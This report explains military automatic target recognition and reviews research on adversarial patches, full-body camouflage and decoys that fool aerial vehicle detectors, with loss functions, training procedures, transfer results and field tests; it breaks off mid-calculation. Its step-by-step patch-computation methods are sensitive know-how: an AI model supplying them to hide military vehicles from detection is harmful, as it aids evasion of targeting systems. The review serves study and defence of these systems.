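# Adversarial camouflage and decoys against military automatic target recognition

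## What is automatic target recognition, and what can go wrong in it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible military targets in sensor data, such as trucks in a drone's video, a destroyer in a satellite picture, or a tank in a radar image. Older systems matched incoming data against stored templates, while many current ones use neural networks, programs that learn what a tank looks like from thousands of labelled pictures.

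Armies have long hidden equipment and built dummies to mislead human observers, and they now try to mislead target recognition software too. A deceived system may fail safe, by overlooking its target and doing nothing, or fail dangerously, by helping to destroy a person or object that was not the intended target. The outcome depends on the trick and on where the software sits between the camera and the weapon.

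### From sensor to weapon

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article, describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps searched satellite images at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, on a summer evening in 2020 while a program scanned the same images for targets. The program marked a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the target of the corps's first such exercise, in late 2020, as an inflatable tank. The two accounts may concern different days. If the tank was inflatable, the software passed its test by identifying an imitation as a tank, which is the error decoys are meant to cause.

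The chain starts with the sensor, usually a camera, an infrared camera or a radar. The sensor's resolution limits how well the later steps can work. Analysts measure resolution as ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank seven metres long is about 23 pixels long in the image. The image then goes to the detector, the model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1.

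The system then applies a confidence threshold and reports only detections that score above it. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, a study led from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted squares of random noise onto jet fighters in overhead images and ran a detector with the threshold at 0.4. The jets it reported had scores from 0.45 to 0.78. One jet went unreported because the detector registered something there but gave it a score of only 0.23.

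Video adds a tracking step. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar describes ATR as detection, then classification, then tracking. During tracking, she writes, the software keeps updating an object's position and projects where it will go. At 30 or more frames a second, a tracker can also discard a box that appears in only one frame, or keep following a truck that the detector briefly loses behind a tree.

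Then a person, or a rule in the software, decides whether to fire a weapon. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* lists the US Air Force's version of the whole sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. ATR is used mostly in the early steps, and Adhikari and colleagues point out that an object the detector fails to report never reaches the operator. A person reviewing the detections can reject a false alarm but gets no cue that the software has missed a tank.

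### Sorting, lock-on and autonomous search

Armed forces put this software to three uses, and the same error has different results in each.

The Pentagon said it launched Project Maven in 2017 to sort imagery for analysts, because it was collecting far more drone video than its people could watch. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, still does this. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, about a 2026 exercise of the Army's V Corps, describes the system as a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles in thousands of hours of surveillance video. Ukraine's military does something similar with VEZHA, its live-streaming system. According to CSIS, algorithms attached to VEZHA rank drone feeds by how much is happening in them, and human operators still do most of the classifying. A false target wastes these analysts' time. A missed target is harder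 to notice, since it may push a whole feed down the queue.

But sorting overlaps with targeting. Maven now also proposes which aircraft and munition to use, and an officer quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe how rapidly he approved its detections.

In lock-on, a person chooses the target and the software steers the weapon to it. A current example is the Ukrainian ZIR kit, a module about the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of strike drone. It detects and locks on to objects from 1 kilometre away and can operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away, even when jamming interferes with the operator's signal. CSIS reports that this sort of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent (Breaking Defense, 2025). These figures measure successful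 engagements rather than recognition accuracy, and much of the gain comes from drones no longer needing constant manual control and a steady radio link.

After a person has chosen a target, the system's lock can shift to something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The miss was harmless, but it would have been dangerous if a civilian car had been in the same spot.

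In autonomous search, a person sets the area and the kinds of object to attack, and the weapon searches for and chooses the individual targets. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 calls such a weapon an autonomous weapon system: one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS judged in March 2025 that this full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. The best-documented current examples are two American weapons still under development: Goalkeeper, an attack drone that ships can launch, and Whiplash, a jet ski packed with explosives. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that each could be sent to find and attack targets on its own. But in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026),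 Manson says that target recognition on these drones "has not been successful", though the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer.

Lock-on and autonomous search differ little in engineering terms. ZIR's makers are already working on a version that would fly, detect and engage targets by itself. In that mode, a false target would lead to an attack unless another safeguard prevented it, whereas with an analyst checking detections it wastes only a few seconds.

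### Misses, false targets and wrong labels

A miss is a real target that the system does not report. A false target is a reported target where there is none. Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people. A wrong label occurs when the system detects an object but assigns it to the wrong class. ZIR's list of classes includes civilian automobiles and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry, so the system can mistake a family car for a lawful target.

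Some wrong strikes have causes other than faulty target recognition. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Accounts that Air Force Times collected in March attributed the strike to outdated coordinates for a neighbouring naval installation, which people had failed to correct, though the Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If those accounts are right, the error was in the stored intelligence rather than in how a detector classified the building.

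Recall and precision describe how often a detector errs. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real targets. The counts below are invented and assume a set of images containing 100 enemy vehicles.

| Confidence threshold | Real vehicles reported | Misses | False targets | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 96% |
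| 0.6 | 72 | 28 | 8 | 72% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 84 | 16 | 21 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 94 | 6 | 141 | 94% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the detector finds 84 of 100 vehicles, a recall of 84 percent. Of its 105 reports, 84 are correct, a precision of 80 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 finds ten more vehicles but adds 120 false targets. No threshold eliminates both missed vehicles and false targets. Researchers often summarize this trade-off as average precision (AP), which is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall and ranges from 0 to 100 percent. A detector with a high AP can still perform badly at the threshold its users have chosen.

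The right threshold depends on the use. An analyst with time to check can tolerate many false targets, but a weapon searching autonomously cannot, so its designers have reason to set the threshold high. A high threshold also makes the weapon easier to hide from, because a pattern on a vehicle then needs to lower the score only a little to turn a detection into a miss. Adhikari and colleagues note that users in practice choose a high precision to avoid too many false alarms. They count a pattern as successful when recall drops sharply at those settings.

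Precision also depends on how rare the targets are, so a test set full of tanks overstates the precision to expect in the field. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was first used in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area of 10 by 10 kilometres produces 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area contains 20 real vehicles and the software finds them all, precision is still only about 2 percent.

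### Accuracy when nobody is deceiving the system

Few figures on accuracy in the field are public. Most are about Maven, and many became public through Manson's reporting. They rarely come with an explanation of whether "accuracy" means recall, precision or something else.

Accounts of Maven's first months conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help. Both accounts could be true if the 80 percent figure was something like recall, because a detector can find four out of five objects and still be wrong in most of its reports.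 The accounts may also describe different weeks and places.

Later figures show that performance depends heavily on where the models are used. Models that succeeded about 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. When the US military used the algorithms on images of Ukraine in 2022, they failed on snow and on Russian tanks, and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent and rose again only after the team gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained.

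The most widely quoted comparison between Maven and human analysts dates from 2024. Air Force Times, drawing on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may well have improved since then, but Manson said in 2026 that accuracy on Chinese vessels, for which the US had collected an enormous amount of data, was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

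Defense One's December 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that year in which an experimental program for recognising missiles did well under perfect conditions but failed after a subtle change in the data. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. A confidence threshold offers little protection against such errors, because the wrong answers also exceed it.

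*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies report for the US Air Force, explains that a model is only as good as its training data. A model trained without images from freezing weather will not be accurate in freezing weather. Such images are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model was trained on. Models cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution input, and they continue to label it.

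People also miss things, so the case for the software does not rest on speed alone. On one drone feed, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a strike. In a later test on the same video, Maven found him in under a second. Still, the software's own misses complicate any claim about deception in the field. A detector that misses a third or more of its targets under ordinary conditions will also miss some camouflaged trucks, and the paint may not be the reason.

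### Camouflage, computed patterns, disguises and decoys

Traditional camouflage, such as nets and landscape-coloured paint, makes an object hard for both people and machines to see. It still works against current software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". An algorithm designs a computed pattern to fool only the detector, by lowering its score or changing the label it assigns, so the pattern may cover only a small part of an aircraft and look garish to a person. A disguise makes a real military object look like another kind of object, usually a civilian one, so that it gets the wrong label. A decoy is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target; both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery.

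Real cases do not always fit these categories. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026. The stripes seem to be aimed at software, but nothing suggests that they were computed, and they make a truck more conspicuous to the human eye. Researchers have also computed patches that led an image classifier to label a naval vessel as civilian, so a computed pattern acted as a disguise. It is also unsettled how well ATR copes with the older methods. A CSIS study lists decoys and camouflage among ATR's most pressing problems, but also credits AI-powered software with countering both.

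## How is a pattern computed that hides a vehicle from a detector?

A detector learns from labelled pictures by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside its neural network. An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of an object or lies near it. To compute one, an attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's colours until the detector stops reporting the vehicle.

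### Training the patch instead of the detector

Adhikari and colleagues adapted their procedure from earlier work on hiding people from surveillance cameras. It runs in a loop:

1. The software starts with a patch of random colours and loads a batch of images in which people have already marked the aircraft.
2. It pastes the patch onto every marked aircraft, after rotating and scaling it, adding some noise and stretching its contrast.
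3. It runs the detector on the altered images and records how confident the detector is.
4. It calculates, for each pixel of the patch, whether a little more red, green or blue would raise or lower that confidence.
5. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the confidence, leaves the detector as it was, and loads the next batch.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed a patch for a car roof that measures 200 by 160 pixels. The software had to set 96,000 colour values, too many for anyone to find such a pattern by trial and error. The team went through its training images 200 times for each patch, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card.

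The second step makes the patch work in more than one picture. A camera will see the pattern from an unpredictable direction and height and in unpredictable light, so the software looks for the patch that does best on average over many random variations. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. An aircraft in an overhead image can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through the full 360 degrees, which made the finished patterns mostly circular.

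The variations matter even in purely digital tests. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) found that aircraft patches trained on rotated, brightened and cropped images lowered the detector's AP to 12.8 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for patches trained without these variations. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed patterns for clothing that hides people from drones. Their pattern hid the wearer from one detector in 93 percent of cases when they varied the person's size during training, and in 59 percent when they did not. But more variation is not always better. Woo and Lee found that adding simulated weather to training did not reliably improve the patch and could make it worse.

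### The three terms of the loss

The software needs a single number to push down, which programmers call the loss. Adhikari and colleagues used this one:

L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. The YOLO-family detectors that the team attacked give every candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. If a box's score falls far enough, the detection disappears. Because L_obj uses only the maximum, each update targets the box with the highest score, and once that score drops below another box's, the next update targets that other box.

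L_nps, the non-printability score, grows when the patch contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Without this term, the software might rely on a bright green that a screen can show but that prints duller.

L_tv, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine, noisy texture that a distant camera would blur away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives the example of a patch two metres wide and 256 pixels across, in an image with a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres. About seven patch pixels fit across one image pixel, and the camera averages them, so detail that fine never reaches the detector.

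The weights α and β set how much printability and smoothness count relative to the main goal. Woo and Lee, who used the same three terms, set α to 0.01 and β to 2.5. They chose 2.5 for smoothness because the patch then looked less unnatural and still worked well.

The printability term is often crude. Shrestha and colleagues point out that most studies calculate it from a generic list of colours rather than from the printer that will be used. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and allowed the patch only the colours their own printer could produce. In simulation, this restriction strengthened the patch against some models and weakened it against others, apparently because the particular hues mattered more than their number or vividness.

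Later studies changed the first term and, with it, what counts as success. Yan and colleagues count a person as hidden if the detector reports nothing nearby or labels what it finds there as anything other than a person. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the detector's confidence in the correct class and treats any incorrect box as a successful evasion. Such scores do not distinguish a vehicle the detector missed from one it mislabeled. The difference matters little for hiding, but it could determine whether a weapon that attacks only some classes attacks the vehicle.

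### The 2020 experiment with aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to hide objects from detectors in aerial images, and most later work on aerial patches cites theirs. They used DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 large images from Google Earth and satellites, and cut the images into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They used 2,200 squares containing aircraft for training and 850 for testing. The detector was YOLOv2, an early YOLO model, already trained on DOTA.

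The team trained patches in five configurations. The first was a large patch, measuring a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, or 4 percent of the box's area. The second was a small patch, measuring a tenth of the width and height, or 1 percent of the area. The third was the same size as the large patch but lay beside the aircraft. The fourth was the same size as the small patch but had muted colours, which the team obtained by adding a penalty for colourfulness to the loss. The fifth used two even smaller patches with about the same combined area as the small one.

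Any patch laid on an aircraft hides part of it, whatever the pattern. The team therefore also tested patches of random noise in the same sizes and positions, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the aircraft.

| Patch | AP with noise | AP with computed pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 points |
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 points |
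| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 points |

Without a patch, the AP is 100 percent by definition, because the team treated YOLOv2's own detections on the unaltered images as the correct answers. The scores therefore measure how many of those detections a patch removed, and they exclude aircraft that YOLOv2 missed without a patch.

The large patch was the most effective. With the confidence threshold set for 80 percent precision, the detector found none of the aircraft that carried it. But plain noise of the same size cut the AP almost in half, so the small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself reduces detection. Muted colours made the small patch much less effective, and two patches worked no better than one. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small format, it outperformed noise by 23.6 points, less than half the margin of the pattern trained at that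 size.

All of these tests were digital. The team used software to paste the patches into existing images and never printed one or laid it on an aircraft. They expected printed patches to behave similarly, since such patches had already hidden people from detectors. They also tested the patches only on the detector they had computed them for, which makes the experiment a white-box attack, one designed with full knowledge of the target model.

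Wise and Plested object that the patches covered a significant portion of the aircraft and stuck out past its edges, so nobody could fix them to a real one. Even a patch that fills only 4 percent of the box around an aircraft can do both, because the box includes the wings and is much wider than the fuselage.

Size-matched controls can also account for most of an attack's apparent effect. Shrestha and colleagues tested roof patches on vehicles in simulated overhead images and found that most of the patches' apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. After they subtracted the control, the pattern itself raised the success rate by no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector, compared with 56 points in the Dutch experiment. The two studies used different targets, detectors and images, and Shrestha and colleagues also limited their patch to real inks, one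 flat panel and detail that the camera could resolve. It is hard to tell which of these differences explains the gap, but an attack rate reported without a control probably overstates the pattern's effect.

### Covering the whole vehicle

A roof patch can work only when the roof is in the camera's view. Full-body camouflage covers the entire vehicle with a computed pattern so that it works from many angles. This pattern is harder to compute because the software must predict how each spot of paint will look from each viewpoint. That requires a 3D model of the vehicle and a renderer, a program that draws the model as a camera would see it.

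The optimisation needs to know how a change in the paint would change the detector's confidence, and ordinary renderers do not provide this information. Lou and colleagues recount that some early researchers trained a second neural network to imitate the renderer, while others used an evolutionary search, which tries many patterns and makes new ones from the best. Newer methods use differentiable renderers, which let the software trace a change in confidence back to a particular point on the bodywork.

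R-PGA, the method of Lou and colleagues, builds its 3D model from photographs, as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. It stores the surface colour separately from the lighting, so the software can re-light the vehicle during training. A pattern that does well on average may still fail from a few angles, and Lou and colleagues found that several earlier methods failed from much the same ones. R-PGA therefore keeps a running score of how hard each combination of angle, distance and lighting has been, and trains more often on the hard ones. If one combination scores a point higher than another, the software picks it about 2.7 times as often. This amounts to minimising a smoothed version of the worst case instead of the average.

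The team computed its pattern against the detector YOLOv3 and tested it in a driving simulator on 4,320 images, which covered six kinds of weather, four distances and every view from level to straight down. Average AP across six detectors, five of which were not used to compute the pattern, fell from 61 percent for the ordinary car to 7 percent. When the team photographed a 1:24 toy car with the printed pattern stuck on, YOLOv3's AP fell from 91 to 28 percent. An older computed camouflage on the same toy lowered it only to 83 percent, so covering a car in odd colours does not by itself explain the result.

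These results come from short distances, because Lou and colleagues were studying self-driving cars. The simulated camera was 5 to 20 metres from the vehicle, and the real one was 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. A surveillance drone may be hundreds of metres up. The pattern was also much less effective against two larger models with broader training, lowering AP from 90 to 74 percent on DINO and from 94 to 67 percent on GLIP.

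### Patterns on the ground and patterns that look natural

A pattern can also lie under the target. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, drew on earlier findings that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the object. They also looked at maps of which pixels influence a detector most, and concluded that the area around an aircraft is key to detecting it. So they cut the aircraft's shape out of the patch and let the software change only the area outside it. The printed mat can be as big as the aircraft and touch it on all sides without covering any of it.

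During training, they placed these patches, each with a picture of an aircraft in the middle, near other aircraft in the images. They then lowered the average objectness of everything the detector found, so that the pattern would hide both the aircraft on the mat and those next to it. They tested the mats with scale models. The aircraft itself needs no paint, but the method only works for parked aircraft because the mat stays on the ground when the aircraft moves.

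Results for patterns beside the target vary widely. The single patch that Adhikari and colleagues laid next to an aircraft was the weakest they tested. Woo and Lee put three strips around a car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. In digital tests the strips cut the detector's objectness scores by 86 percent, more than their roof patch did, but the roof patch held up better outdoors. The strips enclosed the car on three sides, which fits the reasoning of Lian and colleagues, but the two experiments used different detectors and measures of success.

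A pattern that fools software can still give a vehicle away to a person. Wise and Plested tried to make their patch less conspicuous by alternating two kinds of update, one to suppress the detection and one to bring the patch's colours closer to the part of the aircraft it covers. The detector's AP was 6.7 percent with this patch, 7.3 percent with a conspicuous patch computed without the colour constraint, and 68.6 percent with a plain white one. By these figures, matching the colours did not make the patch less effective. But the test consisted of five photographs, and Wise and Plested computed a separate patch for each, so it does not show that one pattern could protect an aircraft in different pictures.

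Yan and colleagues computed a clothing pattern with a loss function that penalises straying from a military palette of shades such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. It also penalises too much or too little local contrast.

With funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image generator to repaint the vehicle. The generator first learns to make the vehicle look like its immediate surroundings, or like something common in that kind of scene, such as the trees around a car park. It keeps the original light and shade to preserve the vehicle's shape. A second stage adds a loss term that falls as the detector's confidence that the vehicle is background rises.

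They tested this on aerial images of New Zealand with a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres. For cars repainted to match their surroundings, the AP of Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, fell from 98.3 to 18.3 percent. Patterns computed against Faster R-CNN also worked on YOLOv8, which the team had not used in training, and reduced its AP from 95.4 to 19.3 percent.

These are some of the strongest aerial results of 2026, but they come from edited images. The generator produces a new paint scheme for each image, whereas a real car has the same paint in all of them. The method also does not model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint, a limitation stated in the paper. Some patterns did lower the detector's confidence when projected onto small 3D-printed cars, which is encouraging for an attacker, but that test is very different from painting a real truck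 and viewing it in sunlight.

The study's evidence on human observers is also weaker than it seems, because participants chose the picture whose style best matched a reference area and were not asked to find the car. They preferred the new method to two older ones in 53 percent of cases when the car was meant to match its surroundings, and in 85 percent when it was meant to match an object typical of the scene.

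### What the attacker has to know

Most of the patterns described so far were made by people who had the target detector on their own computer. An army will seldom have its enemy's detector, so it has to mount a black-box attack, one designed without knowledge of the target model. It obtains or trains a substitute model, computes the pattern against that, and relies on transfer, which means the pattern also works against a model it wasn't computed for. An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the target. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to defend aerial car detectors, tests one attacker who knows nothing about the defence and another who can optimise a roof patch directly against the defended model.

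In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compared five levels of knowledge. They trained a simple neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes such as aircraft, cats and trucks. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel's value by one small step in the direction that increases the model's error. "Architecture" in the table means the arrangement of the network's layers.

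| What the attacker knows | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture but not training data | 15% |
| Training data but not architecture | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes is right about 10 percent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model made it nearly useless. When the team blurred that attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

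These results prove little about fielded systems. The attack altered every pixel after the camera had taken the picture, which an enemy could do only from inside the computer network. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy with that access could also do more destructive things. The model only had to label a thumbnail, not find a truck in a wide landscape, and it was wrong about one picture in four even before the attack. The attacker's substitutes also resembled the model closely. In one test, the attacker guessed the architecture wrong, but the guess was still a network of the same type, with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. A military detector could differ from the attacker's substitute in its whole design, in its sensor and in years of classified training images. Zhang and colleagues present the test only as a demonstration that the attacker's knowledge matters, and advise the Pentagon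 to repeat it on the models it uses.

Results from experiments with real detectors are less uniform. Fang and colleagues found strong transfer to every model they tried, while the full-body pattern of Lou and colleagues lost most of its effect on GLIP and DINO. The clothing pattern of Yan and colleagues hid people from the detector it was computed for in 93 percent of cases and from YOLOv3 in 40 percent. These researchers could all test their patterns on other detectors, but an army usually cannot test its pattern on the enemy's detector and may not learn when the enemy changes the model. Zhang and colleagues note that once a defender has noticed a particular pattern, updating the model to handle it is often trivial.

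## Do printed patterns still work outdoors, seen from the air?

Two field tests had opposite results. In both, researchers printed patches of a square metre or a little more, fixed them to vehicle roofs and filmed from above. An Australian team filming from 40 and 60 metres recorded large drops in a detector's confidence. A RAND team filming mostly from about 120 metres found no frame in which its patch worked as intended.

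### Cars on a street and in a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained to find cars in overhead photographs. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. For each site, they first took several hundred photographs and used them, along with full knowledge of the detector, to compute a patch. The software pasted the patch into these photographs at roughly its real-world size.

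They printed the roof patch on coated paper at 119 by 84 centimetres and tried it on three cars. On the street they also laid printed strips on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park within the pattern without altering the vehicle. They filmed the cars with and without patches, and divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without one. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the score by three quarters. The figures below are for stationary cars.

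| Site | Car | Light | Ratio with roof patch | Ratio with strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Shade | 0.255 | not tested |
| Street, 40 m | White | Sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Sun | 0.509 | not tested |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Sun | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Shade | 0.208 | not tested |

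The roof patch also worked on moving cars in the street, with ratios of 0.343 for the grey car and 0.286 for the white one. Du and colleagues summarise the results as reductions of 25 to 85 percent, although the largest reduction in their figures is 80 percent.

Lowering a car's score hides it only if the score falls below the detector's confidence threshold. Cars without patches scored above 0.9 in the team's examples. At a ratio of 0.25, a score of 0.9 drops to about 0.23, so most detectors would stop reporting the car. At the white car's ratio in the car park, the same score drops only to about 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the car.

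In sunlight, the same grey and white cars were much better hidden on the street than in the car park. Yet the car-park patch had done better when the team pasted the patches into photographs, cutting objectness scores by 88 percent, compared with 71 percent for the street patch. Outdoors, the street patch kept its full effect, but the car-park patch lost much of its effect on two of the three cars. The extra 20 metres of height may be one reason, but the camera, the viewing angle and the surroundings changed too.

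### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California. They collected 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), though in some shots the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the vehicle. They attached a patch four feet square to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route, printed on several kinds of paper and on fabric.

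The team ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the footage. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. The team had retrained one of the others on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the Californian desert. They published three drone frames of the Jeep with a patch on its roof. The satellite version labelled the Jeep a truck in two frames and a building in the third, a close-up. The patch had no apparent effect in any of the three.

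The RAND and Australian patches had different purposes, so "worked" means something different for each. Du and colleagues designed their pattern to lower the detector's score for the car carrying it, while Hartnett and colleagues used a method that increases the detector's total error. In digital tests, Hartnett's patches made the detector report many objects inside the patch and often stopped it from reporting real objects nearby. Such a patch on a roof would replace one box on the Jeep with several, so it could not have hidden the vehicle even if it had worked perfectly. The team knew this and put the patch on the roof for convenience, because the moving Jeep carried it past many different backgrounds.

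Their most quoted digital result needs the same caution. A small patch lowered the Humvee detector's AP from 71 to 14 percent, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 71. But average recall fell only from 77 to 74 percent, so the detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before. Its precision collapsed because it also reported many objects that were not there. These false detections would clutter an analyst's screen, and a weapon searching on its own could take them for targets. For the detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, a larger patch cut recall from 62 to 1 percent, though a random pattern of that size already cut it to 38.

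RAND's companion report and the paper, which share most of their authors, disagree about the desert test. In the report, Zhang and colleagues write that the patches did disturb the software at low altitude. At about 100 feet (30 metres), two of the models marked the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared when the drone flew higher. In the paper, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the printed patches completely failed to cause either misses or false targets. The usual scoring rules count marking one vehicle as two as an error, so the accounts conflict. The two teams may have applied different standards, since Hartnett and colleagues were looking for clusters of false detections on the patch. Some of the paper's evaluations were qualitative, and neither account gives a count of disturbed frames that would settle the matter. The difference matters little to an army trying to hide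 a vehicle, because the models still detected the Jeep.

The detectors in this test took only one to eight hours each to train, which also weakens the result. The satellite version had an AP of 5 percent on its own test images, compared with 28 percent for the winner of the public competition that used the same images. Hartnett and colleagues argue that many real users will also rely on lightly adapted public models. That may be true of a small drone maker, but it is less likely to be true of an army with years of its own imagery.

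### What the patch does and what any patch would do

The AP figures below come from digital tests. The tests included control patches of the same size without the attack pattern, which show how much of the drop in AP comes from covering the car. The two teams scored AP differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Detector and patch | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
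|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee: YOLOv3, roof patch | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Woo and Lee: YOLOv3, three strips | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| Hartnett and colleagues: car detector, small patch | 45% | 40% | 19% |
| Hartnett and colleagues: car detector, large patch | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Hartnett and colleagues: Humvee detector, small patch | 71% | 71% | 14% |

Random noise accounts for 36 of the 50 points of AP that the detector lost with the roof patch, so the results for that patch do not support Woo and Lee's claim that the fall came mainly from the computed pattern rather than from covering the car. The pattern does better on their other measure, cutting objectness scores by 73 percent against 29 percent for noise. The choice of measure also affects their advice on simulated weather, because patches trained with it reduced objectness less, but reduced AP more in all three layouts.

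Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but did not print any, so outdoors they could compare patched cars only with bare ones. In the digital tests, random noise cut objectness by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park. The printed roof patches cut it by 66 to 80 percent on the street, so the computed pattern very probably caused most of that drop. In the car park, the printed patch cut the blue car's score by 79 percent, which suggests that the pattern still worked at 60 metres. It cut the grey car's score by 49 percent and the white car's by 25 percent, no more than digital noise did. Printed noise might have behaved differently, but these two results are no evidence that the computed pattern worked at that distance.

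The table of outdoor results in Woo and Lee's paper credits Du and colleagues, and its eleven ratios and frame totals are identical to theirs. The paper is therefore not a second successful field test, though its description of printed patches, three cars, a tenth-floor viewpoint and a drone at 60 metres makes it easy to mistake for one. So the finding that ground strips do best on a screen while roof patches do best outdoors rests on one experiment, with strips around two stationary cars. Woo and Lee's explanation is still plausible. A roof patch moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground must keep the right position relative to it, and a small placement error or a change of viewpoint disturbs that alignment.

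### Scale

The satellite images that RAND used have a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. The small patch was 160 pixels wide, so on those images it covered

160 × 0.3 m = 48 m

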